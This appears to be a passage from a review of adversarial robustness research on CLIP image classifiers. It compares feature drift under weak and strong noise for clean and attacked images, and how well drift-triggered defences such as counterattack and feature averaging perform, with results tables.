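| 4/255 | 0.1% → 20.6% | 61.5% → 56.0% |

Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet than on average, from 59.7% to 34.0% with the version for stronger attacks. In a later ImageNet test, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also found that clean accuracy fell, from 68.1% to 54.7%, while adversarial accuracy rose from 0.6% to 35.8%.

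### The reversal under strong noise

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured drift over a much wider range of noise. They computed it as the distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x + n)‖, without dividing by ‖φ(x)‖. They used eight datasets, covering general objects, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions, and repeated the measurements on ImageNet and four of its variants.

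Under weak noise, adversarial images again drifted slightly less than clean ones, but under stronger noise they drifted much more. The main experiments used uniform noise of up to 24/255 to measure drift and up to 48/255 to change predictions. These limits correspond to standard deviations of 0.054 and 0.109, compared with 0.009 for noise of up to 4/255. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, for which the researchers chose σ = 0.12. Adversarial images also drifted more under strong changes of colour or geometry.

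Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack moves an image's features into a small, isolated region. In their account, weak noise leaves the features there, while strong noise pushes them back towards those of clean images. The curved boundary in the CIFAR-10 example produces a similar reversal in effective distance, but that example concerns the border between classes, whereas drift is a movement of features.

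The reversal suggests a different trigger, which activates a defence when drift under strong noise is high. For the eight datasets and attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel, the averages were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% | 38.1% |
| Strong uniform noise on every image | 65.5% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Counterattack, triggered by low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
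| Counterattack, triggered by high drift under strong uniform noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Counterattack, triggered by high drift under Gaussian noise | 70.5% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Gaussian feature averaging on every image | 53.9% | 73.7% | 63.8% |
| Gaussian feature averaging, triggered by high drift under strong uniform noise | 72.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% |

Feature averaging computes the mean features of ten noisy copies of an image, then moves the image's features towards that mean and somewhat past it. In the abstract, Malik and colleagues report that the new trigger raised this method's average from 68.4% to 73.2%, but those figures match their detailed results for a different defence, which adjusts the captions.

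Almost all the gain comes from leaving clean images alone. The weak-noise trigger wrongly activated the counterattack for more than 25% of them, while the strong-noise trigger did so for less than 10%. The researchers chose the trigger's threshold on the same eight datasets, which may slightly inflate the gains. But the average also rose on ImageNet and its variants, from 56.1% to 66.2% for the counterattack and from 62.1% to 67.6% for feature averaging.

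### Drift and changes of class

The predicted class depends only on which caption is most similar to the image's features, so the features can drift a long way without changing the class, or cross a boundary after a short move. False stability therefore doesn't by itself mean that adversarial images have a higher agreement rate than clean ones.

For strong noise, the accuracy figures are enough to compare agreement rates. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 raised adversarial accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%, so at least 60% of predictions on adversarial images changed, and the average agreement rate was at most 40%. On clean images, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5%. The error rates before and after noise add up to 58.4%, so at least 41.6% of clean predictions stayed the same. Clean images therefore had a higher agreement rate, though perhaps only slightly. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 gave almost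 the same adversarial accuracy, 60.4%.

In Xing and colleagues' tests, random noise of up to 4/255 almost never restored the right class after attacks of the same strength, and adversarial accuracy stayed at 0.06%.

The difference in drift largely disappeared in FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, two versions of CLIP with adversarial training. Strong noise didn't meaningfully improve their adversarial accuracy either. Malik and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since adversarial training should remove the isolated regions. But Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's features much less sensitive to small pixel changes in general, so a simpler explanation could be that an attack doesn't move those features far enough to produce a measurable difference.

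In both CLIP studies, the attackers knew the model but not the defence. Malik and colleagues consider this appropriate because their system uses strong noise only to detect attacks. But the detectors of Roth and Yu also used noise, and they failed once attackers accounted for them. The accuracy gains for CLIP are therefore evidence of protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence.
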